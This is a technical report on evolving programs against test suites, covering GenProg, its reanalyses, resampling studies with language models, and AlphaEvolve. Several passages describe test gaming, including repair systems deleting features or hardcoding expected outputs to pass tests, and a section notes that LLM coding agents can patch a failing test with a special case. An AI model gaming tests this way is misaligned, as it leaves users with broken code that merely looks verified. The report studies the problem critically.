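In one population, Lenski and colleagues traced every change that led to EQU. The first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them left the program unable to perform EQU. Twenty-two of those 35 were also needed for simpler operations, so much of the code for EQU evolved while programs were being rewarded for those operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared, however, had broken one of the simplest operations and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the program that performed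 EQU, it could no longer do so. A search that always discarded the lower-scoring program would have missed this route to EQU.

The experiment suggests that pass/fail tests can guide a search if they range from easy to hard and the code that passes the easy ones is useful for the hard ones. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing operations with this property, and replied that evolutionary theory requires it. This condition is hard for a test suite to meet. The tests for x² + x + 1 do not meet it when scored only as pass or fail, since D's two passes give little information about how to reach the formula. Programmers usually write tests to catch faults, not to guide a search, and GenProg, a system that evolves bug fixes, had a nearly flat fitness function to work with. Some systems make new tests during the search to try to supply the missing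 intermediate steps.

### Verdicts and error messages

The least helpful feedback is a single pass or fail for the whole suite. A, B, C and D all fail, so a search would be equally likely to build on any of them, and selection has no effect until some program passes. If one candidate in a million is a solution, the search will need about a million attempts. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and when only one result in a million is a pass, it carries about 0.00002 bits on average.

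Even a detailed score usually affects only which programs are selected. C's low total error makes it a likely parent, but mutation then changes C without using the errors, just as it would change D. An error message can help with the change. For C, a reader who saw messages such as "expected 3, got 2" and "expected 1, got 0" would soon think of adding 1.

The same applies to the faulty sorting function from the start of the report. If its suite included the list [2, 1, 2], the score would show one failure. A typical message would show that the function returned [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2], which points to the lost duplicate. If a program crashes, the message often gives the type of error and the line where it happened. The mutation and crossover operators described earlier cannot use such text, but an LLM can take it as input when it writes the next version.

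There is only limited evidence on how much it helps to tell a model why its program failed. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), an LLM made variants of small programs, and software checked that each was valid. The software sent invalid variants back to the model with the reason for the failure, allowing up to five retries before a second model took over. This process always produced a valid variant eventually, but retrying without the reasons might have done so too.

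*EvoOtter* (2026) describes a system that evolves tests for reproducing bugs and compares ways of choosing among the tests. An LLM with access to execution logs chose best in the first phase. In later phases, after crossover, random choice slightly outperformed the LLM. The best method overall used the mutation score, which in software testing measures how many deliberately introduced faults a test detects.

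## What passing every test shows about a program

The search usually stops when a candidate passes every test, and someone then has to decide whether to trust the program. Passing every test is weaker evidence than failing a single valid one, which would prove the program wrong. How strong the evidence is depends on the tests and on where the program came from.

### Plausible and correct programs

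A plausible program passes every test used to select it, while a correct one meets the specification on every input. The distinction comes from research on program repair, where software searches for a change, called a patch, that fixes a bug. Long and Rinard (2016) apply "plausible" to patches in the same sense in *Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) say in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* that a correct patch must fix the bug and change nothing else.

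This function passes the five tests for x² + x + 1 from the earlier example:

```
def f(x):
    answers = {-2: 3, -1: 1, 0: 1, 1: 3, 2: 7}
    return answers.get(x, 0)
```

The program looks x up in a table of the five expected outputs and returns 0 for anything else. It is plausible but not correct, since f(3) returns 0 and should return 13. Anyone who reads the code will notice the error, but the tests cannot distinguish this program from a correct one because both give the same five results.

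Other wrong programs are harder to spot. Consider the formula

x² + x + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x + 1)(x − 2)(x + 2)

The last term is zero at all five tested inputs, so the formula passes the tests for any value of c. It is correct only if c = 0. With c = 1, it gives 133 at x = 3.

Repair systems can produce patches like the lookup table. *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by checking the middle item and discarding half the list. The code miscalculates the middle position. If the only test looks for the last number in a list, a patch can pass by always checking that number's position. With any smaller target, the patched program would check the same position forever.

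A faulty program can pass every test because the tests check too little of what it does or because their inputs cover too few cases. Xiong and colleagues describe a patch that made a chart-drawing method return immediately. It passed because the tests checked only that drawing caused no error. Another patch made a search-and-replace function skip its main loop depending on a setting. It passed because that setting happened to be true in every test the original program passed and false in every test the original program failed.

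Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that programmers can use tests "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take over 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could establish the circuit's correctness convincingly while treating it as a black box, and that the argument had to use its internal structure. (FizzBuzz, with its hundred outputs, is a rare exception.)

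Adding tests does not always help much. The faulty sorting function from the start of the report passes any test whose list has no repeated numbers. Only about one in 100 million lists of ten random 32-bit integers contains a repeat, so a million such tests would have about a 1% chance of finding the fault, while a single test with a repeated number would find it.

### How much a pass is worth

Dijkstra's remark rules out certainty, but a pass can still make it more likely that a program is correct. Let π be the share of correct programs among the candidates that a source produces, and β the false-pass rate, the chance that an incorrect candidate passes the whole suite. Assume for now that correct programs always pass. Out of N candidates, πN are correct and pass, while (1 − π)N are incorrect, of which (1 − π)βN pass. The share of correct programs among those that pass is therefore

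π / (π + (1 − π)β)

The numbers in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| π | β | Correct programs that pass, per 100 million candidates | Wrong programs that pass | Share correct among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 100 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 million | 7 million | about 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 million | 9.9 million | about 9% |

The suite in the first row is by far the strictest, letting through only one wrong program in 10,000. A pass still means little, because only one in a million of the source's programs is correct. The second and third rows have the same false-pass rate, but a pass is good evidence of correctness for one source and poor evidence for the other. For 90% of passing programs to be correct, β would have to be below about 5% for the source in the second row and about one in nine million for the source in the first.

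Passing a small test suite can therefore justify some confidence in code written by a human programmer, who usually gets most of it right, but almost none in a program found by random search.

Long and Rinard measured this share for SPR, a system that generates patches and tests them. They studied 24 bugs for which at least one version of the search could reach a correct patch. For the 13 bugs in the PHP interpreter, which had 8,471 tests, SPR found 197 plausible patches in runs of up to 12 hours, and 15 were correct. For the 11 bugs in other programs, none with more than 773 tests, it found 2,558 plausible patches, and 8 were correct. When SPR was allowed to write more kinds of conditions, it found 10,823 plausible patches for those 11 bugs, but the number of correct ones fell to 6. The larger search space took longer to explore and contained many more wrong patches that passed the tests.

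The formula changes if a test is wrong. Let τ be the chance that a correct program passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general version, which in this notation is

πτ / (πτ + (1 − π)β)

If someone mistyped the expected output for x = −1 as 2, the suite would always reject x² + x + 1, so τ would be zero and every passing program would be wrong. A test can also reject only some correct programs, for instance by requiring one order for tied items when the specification allows any. With π = 0.3 and β = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct programs lowers the share of passing programs that are correct from 81% to 68%.

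### Drawing more candidates

If the success rate is low, a search can keep drawing candidates until one passes. The extra draws make it more likely that the search will find a passing program, but they do not make that program more trustworthy.

Let s = π + (1 − π)β be the chance that a single candidate passes. If the draws are independent, the first pass comes at draw k with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × s. The first pass comes at draw k and is correct with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) × π. Dividing the second by the first gives π/s for every k, which is the same share as before. The chance of ending up with a correct program within N draws is

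(π/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

This rises towards π/s but never exceeds it. With π = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the outcomes are:

| Maximum draws | Nothing passes | Correct program passes first | Wrong program passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 9.1% | 90.5% |

The extra draws do little except replace "no answer" with a wrong answer. That may be harmless if someone checks the program afterwards, but it is worse than having no answer if nobody does.

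### Experiments with language models

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, tested whether a weak LLM could match a strong one by making many attempts. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. They used the original tests to determine which programs passed, and the much larger suites HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to judge which were correct. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

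Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. In many cases, the share of a weaker model's passing programs that were correct was lower than the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a single attempt without any tests. Such a model could not match GPT-4o's accuracy by resampling, however many programs it wrote. Exercises with poor tests caused much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of the 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

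The model Code Llama 7B wrote one of the wrong programs, which was supposed to sort number words such as "three" and "one". It dropped repeated words, much like the faulty sorting function described earlier, and the original tests did not catch the error. Wrong programs that passed the tests also followed instructions about naming and layout less well than correct ones, so style gave some evidence of correctness beyond the test results.

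The larger suites also had faults. In the version of the paper now titled *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP exercises because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause was a checker that raised errors on large numbers, so including those exercises would have made correct programs look wrong.

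They also asked how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program does harm. A correct program earned 1 point, no answer earned 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests lost between 0 and 8 points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own.

This is consistent with π/s being the same at every draw, because that result holds for a single task and the experiment covered many. A model usually solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so most of the later passes come from hard tasks, where π is lower. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of tasks as easy, with π = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with π = 0.13, and took β to be 0.25 for both. From these figures, about 84% of programs that pass on the first attempt are correct. The share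 falls to 58% for tasks that need a second attempt and 42% for those that need a third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a further attempt is worthwhile only when the share is above 50%, so the model should stop after two.

These models are old, so the numbers should not be applied to current ones. But the formula gives a ceiling whenever β is above zero, regardless of the model's age. The same problem appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking of models' solutions and found that sampling more solutions did not close the gap between the two.

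Iyengar's later analysis proves the ceiling and shows that it matters less when there are few draws. With N draws, the chance of success is at most N × β lower than it would be with a suite that never passes a wrong program. If β is 0.001, ten draws reduce the chance by at most one percentage point.

Second, β depends on the model. Using programs and test results that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. This is compatible with the 2024 finding, which was about the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. For example, if a weak model with π = 0.1 and a strong one with π = 0.85 had these two false-pass rates, 88% of the weak model's passing programs would be correct, compared with 95% of the strong model's. The strong model's mistakes would be about 20 times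 as likely to pass, but it would make far fewer of them. Its mistakes are probably also subtler, such as mishandling a rare input rather than getting the whole task wrong. Iyengar recommends remeasuring a suite's error rates whenever the model changes.

Both analyses treat the attempts on a task as independent, but programs written by the same LLM often share mistakes. If a model misreads a task in the same way on most attempts, and the tests miss that mistake, β for that task may be close to 1. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (2026), which studies a method for choosing programs based on their test results, warns that shared errors can violate the method's assumptions.

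### Searches that learn from the tests

Resampling discards each failed program and starts again, so the test results don't affect the next candidate. In genetic programming and coding agents, the results help determine the next candidate, and this can change both π and β.

If a random wrong program has a one in ten chance of passing each of five tests, independently, then β, its chance of passing all five, is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. A search that keeps whichever programs pass the most tests may eventually hold a lookup table with four of the five answers. A variant that leaves those four entries alone needs only to pass the last test. If its chance of doing so is still one in ten, β for such variants is 10,000 times higher than at the start. β rises even though the suite has not changed, because the search now produces wrong programs that are already fitted to most of it.

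Selection can also raise π, because some of the partly successful programs it keeps contain pieces of a correct solution. In Avida, for example, code for simpler operations helped EQU to evolve. A pass becomes better evidence if the odds of a correct candidate, π/(1 − π), rise faster than the false-pass rate, β, and worse evidence if they rise more slowly. If each new pass comes from another entry in a table, β rises and π stays close to zero. If the easiest way to pass more tests is to find the general rule, a pass may be stronger evidence than it would be after random sampling.

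A coding agent faces the same choice when it reads "expected 3, got 2". It can make the test pass by adding the missing 1 to the formula or by adding a line that returns 3 when x is −2. An LLM's knowledge of ordinary code should make it more likely to correct the formula, but researchers have measured test overfitting in LLM systems as well as in older repair tools.

Held-out tests avoid this particular problem because the search doesn't use them. They lose that advantage if someone repeats the search until its result passes them too, since they then help select the program. Zhang and colleagues' repair system instead generates new inputs during the search and discards patches that crash on them, so a patch fitted to the earlier tests can still fail.

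## GenProg: repairing real software by selection against tests

Repairing existing software is easier in one respect than building a program from nothing, as genetic programming must do on benchmark problems, because a large program with a bug is already nearly correct and a fix may be only a few edits away. The project often has a test suite that can score those edits. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) applied this approach to ten C programs totaling about 63,000 lines. Their system became known as GenProg, and other researchers later checked in detail how many of its patches were correct.

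### How GenProg searches for a patch

The user supplies the source code, negative tests that fail because of the bug, and positive tests that already pass and represent what the program must keep doing. The 2009 experiments used one negative test and two to six positive tests per program.

GenProg first narrows down where to make changes, a step called fault localisation. It runs the tests and records which statements they execute. Statements that only the negative test executes get a weight of 1, and those that both kinds of test execute get 0.01. GenProg does not change the rest. In a Tetris game with 6,470 statements, the weights added up to 34.

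The search keeps a population of 40 variants of the original program. Mutation changes each weighted statement with a probability of 0.06 times its weight. It is equally likely to delete the statement, insert a copy of another statement after it, or swap it for another. The other statement can come from anywhere in the program, but GenProg never writes a new one. Weimer and colleagues reasoned that a program that lacks a check in one place probably has a similar check somewhere else. Crossover always combines a variant with the original program, which undoes some of the variant's edits.

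GenProg then compiles each variant and runs the tests. About 32% of variants failed to compile and scored zero. The fitness of the others was

fitness(p) = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

A variant's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. The search stops when a variant passes every test or after ten generations. If no variant has passed by then, GenProg tries once more with a lower mutation rate.

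A successful variant usually contains edits that have nothing to do with the bug. GenProg therefore discards edits until removing any one of those left would make a test fail. This minimisation reduced the average patch from 54 lines to 4.

### The Zune leap-year bug

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune media players froze. The cause was a piece of code that converts a number of days, counted from the start of 1980, into a year. GenProg's developers used this excerpt to demonstrate the system:

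```
year = 1980;
while (days > 365) {
    if (isLeapYear(year)) {
        if (days > 366) {
            days -= 366;
            year += 1;
        }
    } else {
        days -= 365;
        year += 1;
    }
}
printf("the year is %d\n", year);
```

The loop subtracts one year's worth of days at a time. On the last day of a leap year, exactly 366 days remain. That keeps the loop going but doesn't trigger the subtraction, so the loop repeats forever.

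The negative tests were the inputs 366 and 10,593, the last days of 1980 and 2008. The positive tests were 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. In one first-generation variant, mutation inserted a second copy of the "if (days > 366)" block inside the first and an extra "days -= 366" after the block. The extra subtraction ends the loop for the input 366, but the variant subtracts too many days in leap years and gets most other dates wrong.

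In the sixth generation, mutation changed the same variant again. It deleted the original subtraction and the copied block, and inserted one more subtraction that was not needed. The variant then passed all seven tests. With the weights from the 2009 paper, the scores are:

| Program | Positive tests passed | Negative tests passed | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 5 |
| Variant after generation 1 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 11 |
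| Variant after generation 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 25 |

Without the weight of 10, every test would count equally, so the original would score 5 and the first variant 2. Selection would then favour the original and probably lose the stepping stone.

Minimisation removed the unnecessary subtraction, which left this code for leap years:

```
if (days > 366) {
    year += 1;
}
days -= 366;
```

The patch in effect moves one line. Finding and minimising a repair took 42 seconds on average. The patched excerpt prints the right year for every date, but on the last day of a leap year it leaves "days" at 0 instead of 366. If later code used that number to work out the month, the patch would have introduced a new bug that none of the seven tests would detect.

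### What the first patches removed

GenProg found a patch for all ten programs in the 2009 experiments. About 59% of the trials succeeded, each taking around three minutes. Some of the patches fixed the bug by removing a feature. One program, which tidies the layout of source code, went into an infinite loop on certain comments, and the patch removed the program's handling of C-style comments. The Tetris game had a security hole in the code that located the user's settings file, and the patch deleted that code, leaving every player with the default settings.

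Weimer and colleagues reported these losses themselves, writing that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality to repair the fault" unless tests protect that functionality. Their example was a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. GenProg found a patch that kept POST requests working when the tests included a positive test for them, but without that test its patch made the server reject them all.

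They argued that the second patch would still be a reasonable emergency measure, and safer than the common practice of switching a server under attack to read-only mode. That defence is fair when someone knows what the patch has disabled, but it does not help a user who assumes the program works because it passes every test.

### The claim of 55 repairs

In 2012 GenProg's developers reported a much larger experiment, in which the system fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs for about $8 each. The programs included the PHP and Python interpreters and the image library libtiff. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues applied the published patches, ran the patched programs on the test inputs and compared the outputs with the correct ones.

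Only 110 of the 414 patches were plausible. The other 304 gave a wrong result on at least one of the tests that GenProg had used to accept them. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the reported patches was plausible.

Most of these errors came from scripts that checked too little. When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention 0 means success. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, 73 checked only that the exit code was 0, without checking the resulting image, so a patched tool that did nothing and returned 0 would have passed them. Qi and colleagues found that 137 of the 155 libtiff patches were not plausible. They say libtiff's own developers probably wrote these scripts.

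The fault with PHP was in how GenProg ran the tests. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched interpreter, so a patch could affect the script that was testing it. GenProg also read only the exit-code part of the result, which is 0 even when a program crashes with a memory error. A patch that crashed the test script this way therefore counted as a success. Only 29 of 167 PHP patches were plausible.

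Qi and colleagues then examined the plausible patches and judged five of them correct, covering two of the 105 bugs. For each incorrect patch, they had a test that it failed, which makes their verdict harder to dispute than one based on reading the code. They also concluded that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what the software did rather than errors. The success rate among real bugs is therefore a little higher than 2 in 105, though still very low.

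The reanalysis was possible because GenProg's developers had published their patches, code and test scripts. Qi and colleagues repeatedly asked for the patches from PAR, another repair system, but never obtained them.

### Deleting code to pass the tests

Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Some removed a line or block, and others inserted a "return" or "exit" that kept the code below it from running.

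Deleting a feature lets a program pass its tests when only the negative test uses that feature. In libtiff, for example, a check against oversized numbers sometimes rejected valid input. One test included such input, but no test included input that the check should reject. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that could let attackers run their own code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress non-empty files.

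A human developer with the same tests would be unlikely to make either change, because they would know what the check is for. Qi and colleagues concluded that a test suite can be good enough for human programmers but inadequate for an automatic search. When correct candidates are rare, the formula for the share of passing programs that are correct predicts this.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to find out how much GenProg's more elaborate edits contributed. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a "return", or deletes a statement. It works through the most suspicious statements in a fixed order, without a population or crossover, and has fewer than 1,700 patches to try for each bug. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair uses GenProg's kinds of edits but chooses them at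 random, and AE searches in a fixed order.

| System | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The figures for RSRepair come from a subset of the bugs that GenProg had reportedly fixed, and Qi and colleagues examined at most five RSRepair patches per bug. Even so, a program that can only delete code did at least as well as the other three. It found correct patches where deletion, or something equivalent to it, was the right fix.

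Qi and colleagues thought Kali's patches could help programmers find bugs, since many of the patches changed the same line or function as the developers' own fixes. They did not recommend using Kali to fix the bugs.

### Why selection had so little effect

Most of the 105 bugs came with a single negative test. The original program passes all of the positive tests and fails that one. If there are 100 positive tests, the original program's fitness under the 2009 weights is 100, and a plausible patch scores 110. An edit that completes half of the fix but still fails the negative test scores at most 100, no higher than the original program.

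A partial fix can even lower the score. Suppose a program is missing two instructions, one to lock some data before using it and one to unlock it afterwards. Inserting only the lock may make the program wait forever, so it fails tests that it used to pass. That variant is then less likely to be selected, although it is one edit from the solution.

A variant can outscore the original without being plausible only if it passes the negative test and breaks something else. The Zune repair went through such a variant, with the help of a second negative test. In most cases, though, the search had no comparable intermediate improvements to build on, and Qi and colleagues argued that it could easily degenerate into random search.

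The comparison with RSRepair supports this. RSRepair makes one random edit per patch and has no selection, yet its developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg and in fewer trials. Both systems used the same faulty test scripts, so the comparison measured how quickly they found patches that passed those scripts. GenProg's developers had also found in earlier experiments that most of their repairs needed only one or two random changes, and that random search did as well as genetic programming or better on many programs. Genetic programming did better when the fault was hard to localise.

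Better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches, which suggests that weak tests were not the whole problem. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every run that had produced a wrong patch, using the same random seeds. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests to catch these, it found no patches.

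One likely reason is that few correct patches existed among the programs GenProg could produce. The search space of Long and Rinard's system SPR, which can write new conditions, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs. Only three of those patches were also in GenProg's search space. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, in which 3% to 17% of changes, depending on the project, could have come entirely from existing lines of code.

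If the share of correct candidates, π, is zero, a stricter suite can only turn wrong answers into no answer. The rerun doesn't prove that GenProg could never have fixed these bugs, because it covered only the seeds that had gone wrong before and kept the same search limits.

Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues (2015), several of whom developed GenProg, responded on the web page for *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*. They thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problem, and accept that some of the suites are "inadequate for making strong claims about correctness" and that libtiff's is particularly weak. They say that they relied on the tests as each project's developers had defined them because they did not know enough to capture perfectly what those developers intended, and that many test suites in practice have the same weakness. In 2017 members of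 the team published another note on the benchmark, with results from other versions of the scripts.

Weak test suites explain the mistake, but they also count against the original claim, because a repair tool has to work with the suites that projects actually have. In 2019, the 2009 paper won a conference award for its influence, and the original team called their talk *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. In the abstract, they said that some of the paper's ideas had lasted while others had proved less prescient, and they stressed shared benchmarks and reproducible research.

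### Held-out tests on student programs

Qi and colleagues had to examine patches one by one. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured overfitting automatically by giving GenProg one test suite and checking its patches with another. Le Goues, one of GenProg's developers, co-wrote the paper.

The researchers collected 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in an introductory course. The assignments included finding the median of three numbers and counting syllables, and the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor had written one from the assignment's requirements, and the researchers made the other mostly with a tool that generates inputs to cover every branch of the instructor's solution.

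In the main experiment GenProg worked from the instructor's tests, and 778 of the versions failed at least one of them. It found a patch for 60% of those versions. The patches passed a median of 75% of the held-out tests and a mean of 69%. Selection again made little difference, since RSRepair (called by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair, in Smith and colleagues' paper) patched 57% of the versions, with the same median and a mean of 72%.

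Smith and colleagues ran GenProg with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the instructor's tests, and with the full suite. Patches produced with more tests tended to pass more of the held-out tests. Repair was riskiest for programs that already passed most of their tests. A patch to one of these programs was about as likely to break its behaviour on the held-out tests as to improve it.

One of the median programs shows how this happens. It returned no answer when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. In this case GenProg worked from the six generated tests. One of its patches removed part of a correct condition and added

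```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first. Its median happens to be the third number, so the patched program passes all six. But on (6, 2, 8) the program returns 8 instead of 6. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the original program.

With a different random seed, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number only after ruling out the other two. This patch is correct for every input. Both patches have the highest possible fitness, so the random seed determines which one the user gets.

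Smith and colleagues also tested two possible remedies for overfitting, and neither reduced it. The first was to minimise GenProg's patches, since a smaller patch might be less likely to contain special cases for particular tests. The second was to combine several patches for the same bug and return their most common answer, but the patches were too similar to correct one another.

The students' own fixes also failed held-out tests, and the difference between them and the two tools was not statistically significant. The comparison is reasonable because the course's grading system showed students only how many tests they had passed, which is similar to the feedback from a fitness function. But the students also had the written requirements and never saw the tests, so some of their failures were probably ordinary misunderstandings rather than attempts to fit the suite. Beginners are also a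 low standard for a tool meant to repair professional software.

### Real defects in Java

These programs were tiny, so the results may not apply to large ones. In *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, Motwani, Soto and colleagues rebuilt GenProg for Java and ran it on 357 defects from five open-source projects. Using the projects' own tests, it found patches for 49 of them, or 14%.

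Motwani and colleagues judged the patches by generating new tests, with expected outputs taken from the developers' fixed version. They limited this part of the study to 71 defects for which the new tests covered the relevant code well. Only 24% of GenProg's patches passed all the new tests. The share of correct patches may be even lower, because a wrong patch can also pass these tests.

The average patch passed 95.7% of the held-out tests, less than the 98.3% that the defective programs passed before any repair. Both figures are high because most tests of a large program have nothing to do with the bug, so it is misleading to compare the 95.7% with the 69% for student programs. A fairer measure is whether the patch improved on the original. The best patch for each of 33 defects improved the result for a third of them, left it unchanged for 42% and made it worse for 24%.

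Motwani and colleagues found almost no benefit from better test suites. Larger suites led to slightly better patches and higher coverage to slightly worse ones, but together size and coverage explained only about 1% of the variation in the quality of GenProg's patches. These results differ from those of Smith and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Smith and colleagues varied the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured which statements the tests executed. A test can execute a statement without checking its effect, as libtiff's scripts did, so higher coverage does not guarantee that a suite will reject more incorrect patches.

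The choice of repair system made more difference. SimFix, a newer system, takes code from similar places in the same program and adapts it using patterns from past human fixes. It found patches for 68 of the 357 defects, and 46% of its patches passed every held-out test, nearly twice GenProg's share. Qi and colleagues describe a similar gain on the C benchmark. Prophet, which learned the features of successful human patches and tried similar ones first, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, compared with GenProg's two. Both systems tested their patches, as GenProg did, but they were more likely to propose a correct one because they used knowledge of how people write fixes.

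## Evolutionary search with a language model writing the variants

SimFix and Prophet did better than GenProg by using knowledge of how people write fixes. An LLM has much more of that knowledge, and unlike GenProg, it can write new code. Several research groups have therefore kept the evolutionary loop and replaced its random edits with requests to an LLM.

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Gordon and colleagues used an LLM to mutate Python programs that build simulated walking robots. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applied the idea to mathematics and algorithms by evolving one short function inside a fixed program. One of its tasks was online bin packing, where each item must go into a bin before the next arrives and the goal is to use as few bins as possible. The evolved function scores every bin with enough room, and the fixed program puts the item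 in the highest-scoring bin.

FunSearch still relied on trying many programs. According to *The Little Scientist* (2026), it generated 2 million programs for a single mathematical problem, which cost $800 to $1,400. By comparison, a full PushGP run examines 1.2 million programs.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can evolve whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and it needs thousands of LLM responses instead of millions. To use it, a person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with these steps:

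1. Choose: draw a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. Prompt: put these programs and their scores into a request, with instructions and any background the user has provided.
3. Edit: have an LLM propose changes, each consisting of a passage to find in the parent and the text to replace it with.
4. Evaluate: apply the changes and run the evaluator on the new program.
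5. Store: add the program, its scores and its output to the database, where it can become a parent.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe this system in the terms of genetic programming, calling the LLM's edits mutations and the evaluator a fitness function. But the LLM has the scores in its prompt when it writes an edit, whereas mutation in PushGP does not use them. In one illustration from Novikov and colleagues, the LLM writes that an image classifier has only three blocks of layers, and then adds more.

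The database must keep some variety, or the search will only refine one idea. AlphaEvolve's design borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher. The other method divides the population into islands that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Novikov and colleagues also found that using several scores often improved results on the one score they cared about. They suggest that programs which excel on different scores tend to work differently, so showing them to the LLM leads to more varied proposals. Lexicase selection offers a similar benefit by keeping specialists.

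Evaluations can take hours, so the user can arrange the tests from easy to hard and let only promising programs reach the expensive ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, which works for complex numbers. The textbook method uses 64. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. Nobody had beaten 49 in 56 years with a method that also extends to larger matrices, except in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1. The saving over Strassen's method compounds when AlphaEvolve's is applied repeatedly, reaching about 10% for 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, because (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90.

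AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for matrix multiplication methods, rather than evolving the methods directly. It scored each program by the fewest multiplications used in any method the program found, and by how many of the program's random starts reached that number. The second score separated programs that tied on the first.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. Google also uses AlphaEvolve's code in its own operations. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average, and that a 23% speed-up of one component cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

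### A coding agent as the variation operator

In AlphaEvolve, the LLM proposes an edit without being able to try it first. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, gave the whole variation step to a coding agent instead. If Pₜ is the collection of programs and scores after t steps, they write the older design as

Vary(Pₜ) = Generate(Sample(Pₜ))

where a fixed rule does the sampling and an LLM does the generating. Their replacement is

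Vary(Pₜ) = Agent(Pₜ, K, f)

where K is a library of reference material and f is the scoring function. The agent decides which earlier programs to read, what to change and when to run the tests. One variation step can include many failed attempts.

Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA used AVO to look for a faster attention kernel. Attention is the operation that lets an LLM combine information from different tokens, and a kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Any kernel that gave a wrong result scored zero, and the others scored by speed. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, ran for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions, each at least as fast as the best before it.

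The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, a leading open-source kernel. Engineers had spent months optimising both. For one of the two types of attention, however, the advantage on shorter inputs was within measurement noise.

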